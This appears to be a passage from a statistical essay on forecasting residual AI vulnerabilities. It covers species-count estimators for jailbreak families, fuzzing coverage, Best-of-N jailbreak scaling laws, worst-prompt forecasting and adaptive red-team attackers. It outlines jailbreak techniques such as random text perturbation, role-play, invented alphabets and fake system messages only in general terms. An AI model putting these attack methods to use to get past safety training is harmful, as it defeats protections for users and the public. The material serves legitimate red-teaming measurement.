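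In 2014, Massacci and Nguyen compared most of the published vulnerability discovery models on web browsers, scoring both their fit and their forecasts of later reports. A straight line was the best choice for the first six to twelve months after a release, and S-shaped logistic curves did better later. A straight line never levels off, so the best model during the period when a forecast would be most useful to a developer could not estimate the eventual total of vulnerabilities.

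### Holes that AI found in mature code

If a discovery curve is flat because few vulnerabilities remain, a new search method should also find few. In 2026, AI models gave security researchers a new way to search software that people had been attacking for decades.

The PHP project released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026 for two critical flaws in its programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). This shows that PHP still had serious flaws after years of scrutiny. It is weaker evidence about any forecast for the older code, because most bugs are in recently added code, as Anderson notes, and a flaw added after the forecast would not count against it.

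Two other flaws were certainly old. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to secure widely used software, and reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a 50% chance of another five million clean runs. That forecast could well have been correct for the same tools, but it did not apply to a method that reads the code and works out which input would cause a failure.

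The FFmpeg case is therefore a good example of a search method running out of flaws it can find. OpenBSD is harder to interpret. Reports can become less frequent while some holes remain, so one old flaw doesn't show that Ozment and Schechter were wrong about the trend. If AI models find many old holes in OpenBSD per hour of searching, the earlier decline in reports mostly reflected the limits of human auditors and their tools. If they find few there but many in less carefully maintained systems, reports fell largely because OpenBSD had fewer holes left.

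AI also weakens Rescorla's assumption that people find holes in random order. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six holes that the developers of dnsmasq, a small network program, fixed in a single 2026 release. With only six holes, the 95% interval for the overlap runs from about 22% to 96%. But if models tend to find the same holes, rediscovery is more likely than it would be in random order, and a defender has more reason to repair each hole before an attacker's model finds it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* gives the probability that the defender finds a hole first as δ_d/(δ_d + δ_a), where δ_d and δ_a are the rates at which defender and attacker discover holes. If AI doubles both rates, this probability stays the same, but it falls if only the attacker speeds up.

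## What do attacks seen once reveal about attacks not yet seen?

A growth curve uses only the dates of discoveries. Many test records also show how often testers found each kind of attack, and those counts help estimate what they missed. A red team that keeps finding the same few kinds has probably seen most of what its methods can produce, but if half the kinds have turned up only once, many more probably remain. Statisticians have used such counts since the 1940s, and some of their methods don't require a formula for the discovery curve.

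### Butterflies and Shakespeare

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 species twice, 44 species three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer that Good and Toulmin's formula of 1956 produces. It alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

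118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

An earlier paper with the same main title, Efron and Thisted's *Estimating the number of unseen species* (1976), applied the method to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Efron and Thisted estimate that an equal volume of newly discovered Shakespeare would contain about 11,460 words that the known works lack. They add that the new works would have to resemble the old ones, so the estimate would fail if the discovery consisted of business letters.

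For attacks, a successful submission can take the place of a butterfly, and an attack family the place of a species. Suppose a contest collects 200 successful attacks on a chatbot, and the judges sort them into 60 families:

| Times seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 24 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 each |

### The chance that the next attack is new

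The easiest quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a new kind. Hide one of the 200 submissions and look at the other 199. The hidden one belongs to a new family only if its family appears exactly once in the full list. Do this for each submission in turn, and 24 of the 200 are new. The estimate is therefore

f₁/n = 24/200 = 12%,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. Alan Turing devised this estimate while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had also given Good a simple justification, but Good later forgot it, according to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*.

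A short calculation in Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, shows why the estimate works. If each submission belongs to a certain family with probability p, that family appears exactly once among n submissions with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all families and dividing by n gives

E[f₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1).

The same sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 submissions, since a family is absent from all of them with probability (1 − p)^(n−1) and, when absent, adds p to the missing mass. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, because it matches the missing mass one submission earlier, but with 200 submissions the excess is less than 0.2 percentage points.

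Chance in the sample matters far more. One of the intervals that Chang and colleagues tested is

f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n,

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. For the contest, this gives 12% plus or minus about 7 points. Smaller samples are much worse. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, discuss a language model that answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which came up once, so the estimate is 20%. The same formula would put the upper end of the interval at about 55%. A red team with only 15 successes would learn little from this method.

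The 12% means that about one in eight further successful attacks would belong to a new family, provided that similar people went on attacking in the same way. It is not the chance that an attack succeeds, because all 200 submissions were successes. An organizer could use this estimate to decide whether to extend the contest, since finding each new family would take roughly eight more successful submissions.

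### A lower limit on the number of families

The missing mass does not determine how many families remain, because ten families or ten thousand could share the same 12%. Chao's formula of 1984 gives a lower limit on the total. If S is the number of kinds already seen, the limit is

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 60 + 24²/(2 × 12) = 84.

To see where it comes from, suppose that each family would appear λ times on average in a contest of this size, with a different λ for each family, and that the actual numbers of appearances are Poisson variables. The expected numbers of families seen never, once and twice are then

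f₀ = Σ e^(−λ), f₁ = Σ λe^(−λ), f₂ = ½ Σ λ²e^(−λ).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, f₁² cannot exceed f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal only when every family has the same λ. If some hidden families are much rarer than others, there are more than 24. The observed counts vary by chance, so 84 is an estimate of a lower limit, and a similar contest would give a somewhat different number.

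Using more of the counts can raise the lower bound. For Shakespeare, Chao's formula gives about 24,000 unseen words, while Efron and Thisted used the first nine counts and estimated at least 35,000.

No similar method can give an upper limit. Efron and Thisted ask the reader to imagine that Shakespeare knew another million words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a body of work this size. On average, only one of them would have appeared, so the counts would look almost the same. Likewise, a million extra, equally rare families in the contest would add about one submission to the 200, and the true total would be over a million instead of 84.

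A formula that fits the counts well doesn't solve this. Fisher's model, which uses two adjustable numbers to describe how common the species are, reproduced Shakespeare's word counts extremely closely, but the fitted version had an infinite vocabulary. "The data agree very well with a model we know must ultimately fail," Efron and Thisted wrote. Reliability growth models have the same weakness when an analyst uses them to find an asymptote.

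### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The formula that gave Corbet 75 new species extends to a new sample t times the size of the first. A family that would appear λ times on average in the first contest is absent from it, and then present in the second, with probability e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding the bracket as a series in λt and adding over all families gives

new families ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

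For a second contest of equal size, t is 1 and the estimate is 16 new kinds. Efron and Thisted's rough standard error is about 8, the square root of the number of kinds already seen.

If further submissions more than double the total, t exceeds 1 and its powers grow rapidly. With 400 further submissions, t is 2, and the one family seen 23 times adds 2²³, or about 8.4 million, to the estimate. The formula then predicts 8.3 million new families from 400 submissions. Orlitsky and colleagues limit this growth by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cuts, so that errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

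Two other methods rely on assumptions about the families nobody has seen. The formula in Böhme (2018), *Assurance in Software Testing*, takes Chao's lower limit as the true total and, in effect, treats the hidden families as equally common. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, deals with distant forecasts by assuming that the number of kinds grows as a power of the sample size, with an exponent of f₁/S, here 0.4. This is how many new families each method predicts:

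| Method | 200 more submissions | 400 more | 1,800 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Toulmin | 16 | 8.3 million | Meaningless |
| Good-Toulmin with averaging | 16 | 26 | About 50 |
| Chao's total | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| Power law | 19 | 33 | 91 |

The usable forecasts rest on different assumptions but nearly agree for a second contest of the same size. For a contest nine times as large, they range from 24 to 91. For still larger contests, the power-law forecast keeps rising, while the forecast based on Chao's total stays at 24.

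Orlitsky and colleagues proved that part of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Their averaged estimates work for every possible mixture of common and rare kinds, as long as t is no more than roughly the logarithm of n, and no other method can forecast much further. That limit on t is only accurate up to a constant factor, which matters in small samples. Their bound on the squared error, as a share of the largest possible, is on the order of n^(−1/t). For 200 submissions, that is 0.07 at t = 2 and 0.35 at t = 5, while always guessing half the maximum would give an error of at most 0.25. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee a useful forecast for a contest five times as large, even though the logarithm of 200 is 5.3. Doubling the limit on t also requires squaring the sample, from 200 submissions to 40,000.

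### When the missing mass is very small

An error of a few percentage points hardly matters when the missing mass is 12%, but it is far too large for a developer who wants to show that only one in ten thousand successful attacks is of a new kind. If a much larger contest collected 10,000 successes, with two families seen once and none seen twice, the estimate would be 0.02%. The interval that Chang and colleagues recommend for such low counts would run from about 0.002% to 0.07%, a thirtyfold range.

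Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimate of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every mixture of kinds as the sample grows. Their proof uses pairs of populations in which each successive group of kinds is half as common as the last. The two populations in a pair can produce identical samples even though the missing mass in one is 7/5 of that in the other, so any estimate based on the sample must be wrong for at least one of them.

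The theorem guarantees only that estimates will sometimes be wrong, by a tiny relative error and with a tiny probability. It does not apply to absolute error, which is what the interval of plus or minus 7 points describes. Earlier work that Mossel and Ohannessian cite shows that f₁/n achieves a small relative error when the population has a heavy tail, meaning many rare kinds that together remain fairly common. Nobody knows whether attack families have such a tail, so a developer who claims to have measured a very small missing mass is relying on an assumption about the rarest attacks, which have the least data.

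### Treating program behavior as species

Software testers have seriously tried these tools. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. Böhme met a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices, and learned that its researchers decided when to stop testing mostly from experience.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes counting species, where each input to a program is a specimen and its species is the path the program takes in processing it. A crash counts as a separate species, so when nothing has crashed, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

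In a one-week test of the image library libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs in the first 12 hours and found 4,944 paths. It had reached 447 of them exactly once and 70 exactly twice. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and by Chao's formula the fuzzer had found 78% of all paths. After another 12 hours, these estimates were 0.8 in a million and 98%. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths.

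This is a useful guide to when to stop, but the 12-hour estimate implied about 6,370 paths in total, while Böhme's estimate at the end of the week was 5,408. Chao's formula should give a lower limit, but its 12-hour estimate was probably too high. The formula assumes that the chance of reaching each path stays the same, but this fuzzer changes those chances by keeping inputs that reach new code and building later inputs from them.

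Böhme also ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated total came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four programs and took 48 hours for the other two. But the reference value was based on what the fuzzer had found by the end, so it could be too low. In a test on the XML library libxml2, for example, the fuzzer had found about 6,700 paths after 48 hours, and the estimated total was about 9,900. Böhme let this test continue to 800 hours, by which time the fuzzer had found more than 10,800.

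Some campaigns also leveled off and then jumped. One on libjpeg-turbo jumped from about 2,000 paths to 2,500 after about 65 hours. Böhme attributes such jumps to inputs that open up code the fuzzer could hardly reach before, such as an input with the exact "magic number" that a file format requires. In the week-long test, the forecast made after ten minutes was that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the library's code after 15 minutes, but it had actually run 83.3%. Forecasts made after an hour or more were mostly within one percentage point.

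### Testers who learn

A tester who builds on earlier finds gets better at finding more, so the early counts make the remaining risk look too low. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias. The paper reports that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially below the true risk for fuzzers that learn. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the true risk to reach that level. The paper also develops estimators that allow for the learning.

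Nearly all strong attacks on AI systems involve learning from earlier attempts. An automated search refines its best prompts, and people read about what worked last week. So the contest's 12% is probably too low for attackers who have studied all 60 families before they start. A correction made for fuzzers may not transfer, because a fuzzer learns by a fixed procedure that its developers can analyze, and people don't come up with new ideas that way.

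The estimate can also be too high, because one input to a program usually covers many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the 100th test enters a long, rarely used branch for the first time, and the number of pieces seen once rises from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 tests gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. The paper's remedy is to count the tests that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three of these, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this change cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

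Contest organizers would need the same correction if they labeled techniques instead of whole attacks, because a single submission could add three new techniques, for example by combining role-play, an invented alphabet and a fake system message.

### From users to attackers

In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the estimate to beta testing. They treat each report as a random user encountering a defect, and use f₁/n as a conservative estimate of the chance that a user will encounter a defect the test missed. Developers don't need separate data on how often people use each feature, because the reports already reflect it.

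They describe the estimate as an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, each sample contained 25 encounters with 20 equally common defects. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples. The upper end of a confidence interval is a better bound. For the contest, that is about 19% instead of 12%.

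Their argument works for users because tomorrow's users will behave much like today's. But attackers share methods, so a method that only one contestant in a thousand would think of can account for most attacks a week later. The missing mass measures how often people like the contestants would come up with a new method, but it does not limit how often attackers will use that method once they have it.

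### What goes wrong with contest data

Even as a description of the contest, the estimate depends on how people produced and recorded the submissions, because contestants copy each other. Suppose that 12 of the 24 families seen once each attract a single imitator. There are now 212 submissions, with 12 families seen once and 24 seen twice. The copying hasn't changed which families have been found or how many remain, but the estimated missing mass falls from 12% to 5.7%, and Chao's limit on the total falls from 84 families to 63.

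The natural remedy is to count independent sources. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species cluster together, so treating each day's catch as independent is more realistic than treating each specimen that way. Similarly, several divers surveying fish may report the same animal. A contest organizer could count each family at most once per team, or once per group of teams that share notes. This helps only if the organizer knows which teams shared notes. It also fails if one idea can open up many families at once. In Eriksson's extreme case, all the animals live in a single cave, so explorers find either none or all of them, and no count of earlier finds helps.

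How judges define a family can matter even more. If a judge decides that 12 of the families seen once are variants of the most common family, the missing mass drops from 12% to 6% and the estimated total drops to 54. If another judge instead splits each of the 12 families seen twice into two, 48 families are seen once and none twice, and the missing mass doubles to 24%. Chao's formula doesn't work when f₂ is zero, and the usual substitute, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, gives 1,200 families. Both judges could defend their decisions, so the sorting rules need to be fixed before anyone sees the counts, and a second judge should sort the same attacks independently.

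Duplicates may also be missing from the record. Many bug bounty programs pay only the first person to report a flaw, so later finders have little reason to report it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that their method needs real encounters, not a list with one entry per defect. If the contest had kept only one submission per family, all 60 families would appear once, and the estimated missing mass would be 100%. Prizes for originality have a similar but milder effect, because they discourage common methods that work.

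Finally, a successful attack is counted only if the judges recognize it as a success. Böhme makes this point about fuzzers, whose guarantees cover only the kinds of fault that the testing tools can detect. A judge trained to look for weapons instructions may miss an attack that extracts the same information in harmless-looking pieces, and that family of attacks would then never be counted.

To make the estimate possible, an organizer would have to publish every successful submission or its family label, including duplicates, along with the team and time. For each of two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran produced about as many successful attacks as the invented contest, so sorting those attacks into families and grouping them by contestant would be a reasonable first trial.

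### From families to broken requests

To estimate a failure rate rather than a count of families, testers can use the same formulas with forbidden requests as the species and successful attempts as the specimens. Suppose an attack has succeeded on 17 of 100 requests, including six on which it succeeded once and three on which it succeeded twice. Chao's formula gives 17 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 23, so the same attack would probably succeed on at least 23 requests if the testers continued. The total cannot exceed 100, the number of requests on the list.

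In the earlier chatbot example, the rewording program would have broken most of the 17 vulnerable requests many times by the end of round three. With no request broken exactly once, the estimated missing mass is zero and the estimated total is 17. Both estimates are sensible for that program, but they don't account for the long conversations that succeeded in round four, because the program would hardly ever have produced them.

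## Can a small attack budget predict the results of a large one?

A small budget can predict the results of a large one quite well if the attacker only repeats the same method. Researchers have used 100 tries at each request to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries, and the forecasts were within about two percentage points on average. Forecasts are much less reliable over longer ranges, and they can fail completely when the attacker learns from earlier tries.

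### Repeating one attack

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a simple attack. A program makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as capitalizing letters, and sends each new version to the model until the model complies or the budget of N tries runs out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. Sending each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unchanged, worked for 0.6% of them. Best-of-N worked for 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000.

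The success rates roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR@N) = aN^(−b).

Hughes and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points across several models and text, image and speech inputs. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

A few of the curves seemed to level off because of how the attacks were run and scored, not because of the models' defenses. The program stopped attacking a request as soon as an automatic judge recorded a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken even though the program had not used its remaining tries.

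*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains where the power law comes from. If each try at a request works with probability θ, all N tries fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average of this probability over many requests falls more slowly, because the easy requests break first, as in Littlewood's model of software faults. The average follows a power law if the distribution of θ across requests also follows one near zero.

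### From 100 tries to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), where α and β are adjustable. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this density gives the share of requests that survive N tries:

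1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, the right-hand side is close to a constant times N^(−α). The requests that survive N tries are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests is proportional to N^(−α). A small α therefore means that many requests are very hard and extra tries add little.

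To estimate α and β, testers make n tries at each of K requests and count the successes, kᵢ for request i. Maximum likelihood then picks the values that maximize

Σ ln B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − K ln B(α, β),

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). It would be simpler to estimate each θ as kᵢ/n. But a request that survived all 100 tries would then have an estimated θ of exactly zero, and the forecast would never let it break.

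Dividing the power law at N by the power law at n removes the constant and leaves a short formula:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack breaks 20% of requests within 100 tries, and α is 0.4. Since (100/1,000)^0.4 is about 0.40, the share of unbroken requests falls from 80% to about 32%, and ASR@1,000 is about 68%.

The short formula is accurate only if β is much smaller than n. For other cases, Feng and colleagues add β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N. The correction matters here because, with α at 0.4, a Beta distribution gives 20% after 100 tries only if β is about 134. The corrected forecast is 57%. In their own experiments β never exceeded about 16, so the correction would have been small.

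Those experiments covered three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automatic judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each one, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 tries at each of the 159 HarmBench requests, drew 100 of those tries at random, and forecast ASR@1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method that uses kᵢ/n. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results average 1.66.)

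Half of these cases were easy to forecast because the attack's success rate ended above 95%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER was off by an average of 2.5 points and the simpler method by 17.3. SABER's largest error was six points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. It underestimated the attack's success more often than it overestimated it, which would make a developer too confident in the defense.

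The same formula can estimate how many tries an attacker needs. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 tries, and the true number was 484.

Forecasts like these matter because an attack that is weaker on the first try can become stronger over many tries. Feng and colleagues compared random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, against GPT-4.1 mini. Based on the fitted distributions, random changes succeed on about 15% of first tries and ADV-LLM on 27%. Random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries they had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM broke some requests easily but had almost no chance on many others, so its α was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for random changes.

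### An asymptote of 100% by assumption

With unlimited tries, SABER's forecast is 100% whatever the data, because a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking. The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted also approaches 100% as tries increase. But some requests may never break, for instance because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a share π of requests never breaks, so the forecast levels off at 1 − π.

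Estimating π is the hard part. The table compares two invented sets of requests. The first follows the Beta distribution from the example above. In the second, half the requests never break, and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 1.6 and β = 266.

| Tries per request | Every request can break | Half can never break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
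| 1,000 | 57% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Up to 100 tries, the two curves never differ by more than 0.2 percentage points. The counts of successes also do little to distinguish the two cases. In a list of 100 requests, about 14 would break exactly once in the first case and 13 in the second, and chance alone causes bigger differences than that. An analyst who picked the wrong case would be off by 11 percentage points at 1,000 tries, which may be tolerable, but by 50 points at the limit.

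### Does the exponent stay fixed?

In a longer test, Biroli (2026, *Escaping Alignment*) found that the power law's exponent rose as N grew, from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli made 10,000 tries at each of 400 requests on two versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Most tries added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, instead of changing the prompt's text.

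Biroli therefore replaces the Beta distribution with one that is close to log-normal, in which the logarithm of θ follows a bell curve. The new distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. This could also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

Both methods used results from 100 altered prompts per request to forecast the results for 10,000. The new method's forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other. But Biroli had sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 prompts, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts drew on 30,000 answers per request. The result is therefore good evidence about the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that a small budget is enough to find it.

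The end of such a curve also depends on the list of requests. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all of them, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest request, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially as the attack budget grows. Other researchers had reported that attack success rises faster at large budgets, and Biroli argues that their limited lists of requests caused this.

A forecast can accurately predict a judge's verdicts and still be wrong about harm. One of Biroli's automatic judges flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample without knowing the verdicts found that 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter judge. The method forecast both judges' results about equally well. Under the stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests were still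 unbroken after 10,000 tries. The log-normal distribution, like the Beta, implies that all of them would eventually break.

All these formulas also require the tries to differ from each other. If an attacker sends the same text to a model that always gives the same answer, a thousand tries reveal no more than one. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to a request by the number of tries. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

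### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

An attack budget can also grow by adding new prompts instead of retrying the same requests. A developer may test 1,000 prompts without seeing a failure, then release the model to users who send 100,000 prompts of the same kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst of those prompts will be.

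They start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This probability is often tiny but above zero, even for prompts that the model nearly always refuses. Each p becomes a score, −ln(−ln p), and the analyst keeps only the ten highest. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores from many distributions follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a nearly straight line. Extending this line gives a forecast for the worst of n prompts:

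−ln p(n) = Cn^(−k).

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 prompts produces it once in 10,000 answers. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, and under the formula it falls by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

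Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error, measured on a log scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test prompts. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority of very bad ones must account for much of the average error. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, versus 72% for the log-normal curve.

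Those results are for the probability that the model produces one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but usually tiny. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained the key information. The forecasts' average error in that test was 0.17 on the probability scale from 0 to 1, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half its tries.

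Estimating each probability from repeated answers takes a lot of compute, so *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the same statistical theory with a more efficient way to estimate the probabilities.

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and study only attackers who do not adapt. They note that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

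### The same attacks with a more capable attacker

Automated attacks that rely on a language model may improve whenever a better model comes out. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would agree to attack, and ran four published attacks on 29 targets. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

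They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and converted every score and success rate x to logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). For a given target,

logit(ASR) = kδ + b, where δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker with a score of 62%, about the highest in the study, would break 9% of the requests on a target with a score of 80%. An attacker that also scored 80% would break 31%. If someone released an open model that good, the target's failure rate would more than triple even though the target had not changed.

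The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of open targets also closely matched the results for leading closed models, which were more capable than every attacker in the study. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training. With these four excluded, a curve based only on the target's capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target.

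A better attack method also moves the curve, so the forecast applies only to more capable models that use these four attacks. Panfilov and colleagues go further and predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. To make this prediction, they treat people as a single attacker with a fixed score of 89.8%, though they acknowledge that people learn and can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people broke even the scenarios that had defeated the automated search.

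### When the attacker learns

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much an attacker gains from learning, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In one, the target model reviews a conference paper and the attacker writes the rebuttal to try to get the paper accepted. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target. In each of 945 contests, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies, while the target started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

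Counting only the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives somewhat higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) For all three targets together, the successes came as follows:

| Rounds | New successes per round | Success rate by the end |
|---|---|---|
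| 1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 16 | 3.7% |
| 4–5 | 6.5 | 5.1% |
| 6–10 | 7.4 | 9.0% |
| 11–15 | 4.6 | 11.4% |

The number of new successes rose from 3 to 16 per round, which repetition alone is very unlikely to explain. If the attacker had the same chance in every round of a contest, the expected number of new successes would fall, because the easiest contests would end first. A rise this large would then occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Anyone with round-by-round results can make the same check before fitting a scaling law, although a fall in new successes wouldn't prove that the attacker had stopped learning.

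A separate experiment tested the effect of memory. On three scenarios, attackers who had 15 tries and could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same number of tries but no memory succeeded in none. A scaling law fitted to the attackers without memory would have been based on about 540 failures and no successes, which would have given no indication that attackers with memory would succeed in 36% of contests.

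The attackers could reuse some of what they learned. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests. The messages worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two. The probability θ in SABER therefore depends on what the attacker already knows, as well as on the request and the defense. It can rise from near zero to above one half within a day if somebody finds the right approach.

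The target's memory also affected the success rate. In another experiment, attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the target started each round afresh and 31% when it kept its memory of earlier rounds, so a forecast for one set-up would be wrong for the other.

Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they had three times as many contests, so part of the gain may have come from the larger budget.

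Scaling laws can therefore predict how often an attacker will succeed after making more tries with the same method or drawing more prompts from the same source. The errors are small for a tenfold increase but can be large for a hundredfold one. Some evidence suggests that scaling laws can also predict the success rate of a more capable model running a known attack. If the test included only repetition, they can't predict the success rate of an attacker who starts to learn or switches to a new attack family.

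Developers can partly get around this by counting a whole campaign as one try. If every campaign starts from scratch and runs for 15 rounds, the campaigns are independent repetitions even though the attacker learns within each one. SABER could then use ten campaigns per scenario to forecast the result of a hundred. It still could not forecast the result if each campaign ran for 150 rounds, or if each attacker started with the previous attacker's notes.

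## When can the data reveal a limit?

A discovery curve can reveal a limit only if the testers have good reason to believe that their methods would find every remaining attack. That reason has to come from outside the curve, which records only the attacks that someone has found. With a fixed threat model and a varied group of attackers, a developer can sometimes justify a projection over the next round or two. Projecting to the true failure rate takes stronger evidence, such as a mathematical proof.

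### A limit that exists but can't be estimated

Leakage on a fixed list of targets must approach some limit if the defense doesn't change. But the limit may be 100%, and we can't infer from its existence how soon the curve will get near it. Growth curves with very different asymptotes can fit the same series, so a good fit doesn't establish the limit.

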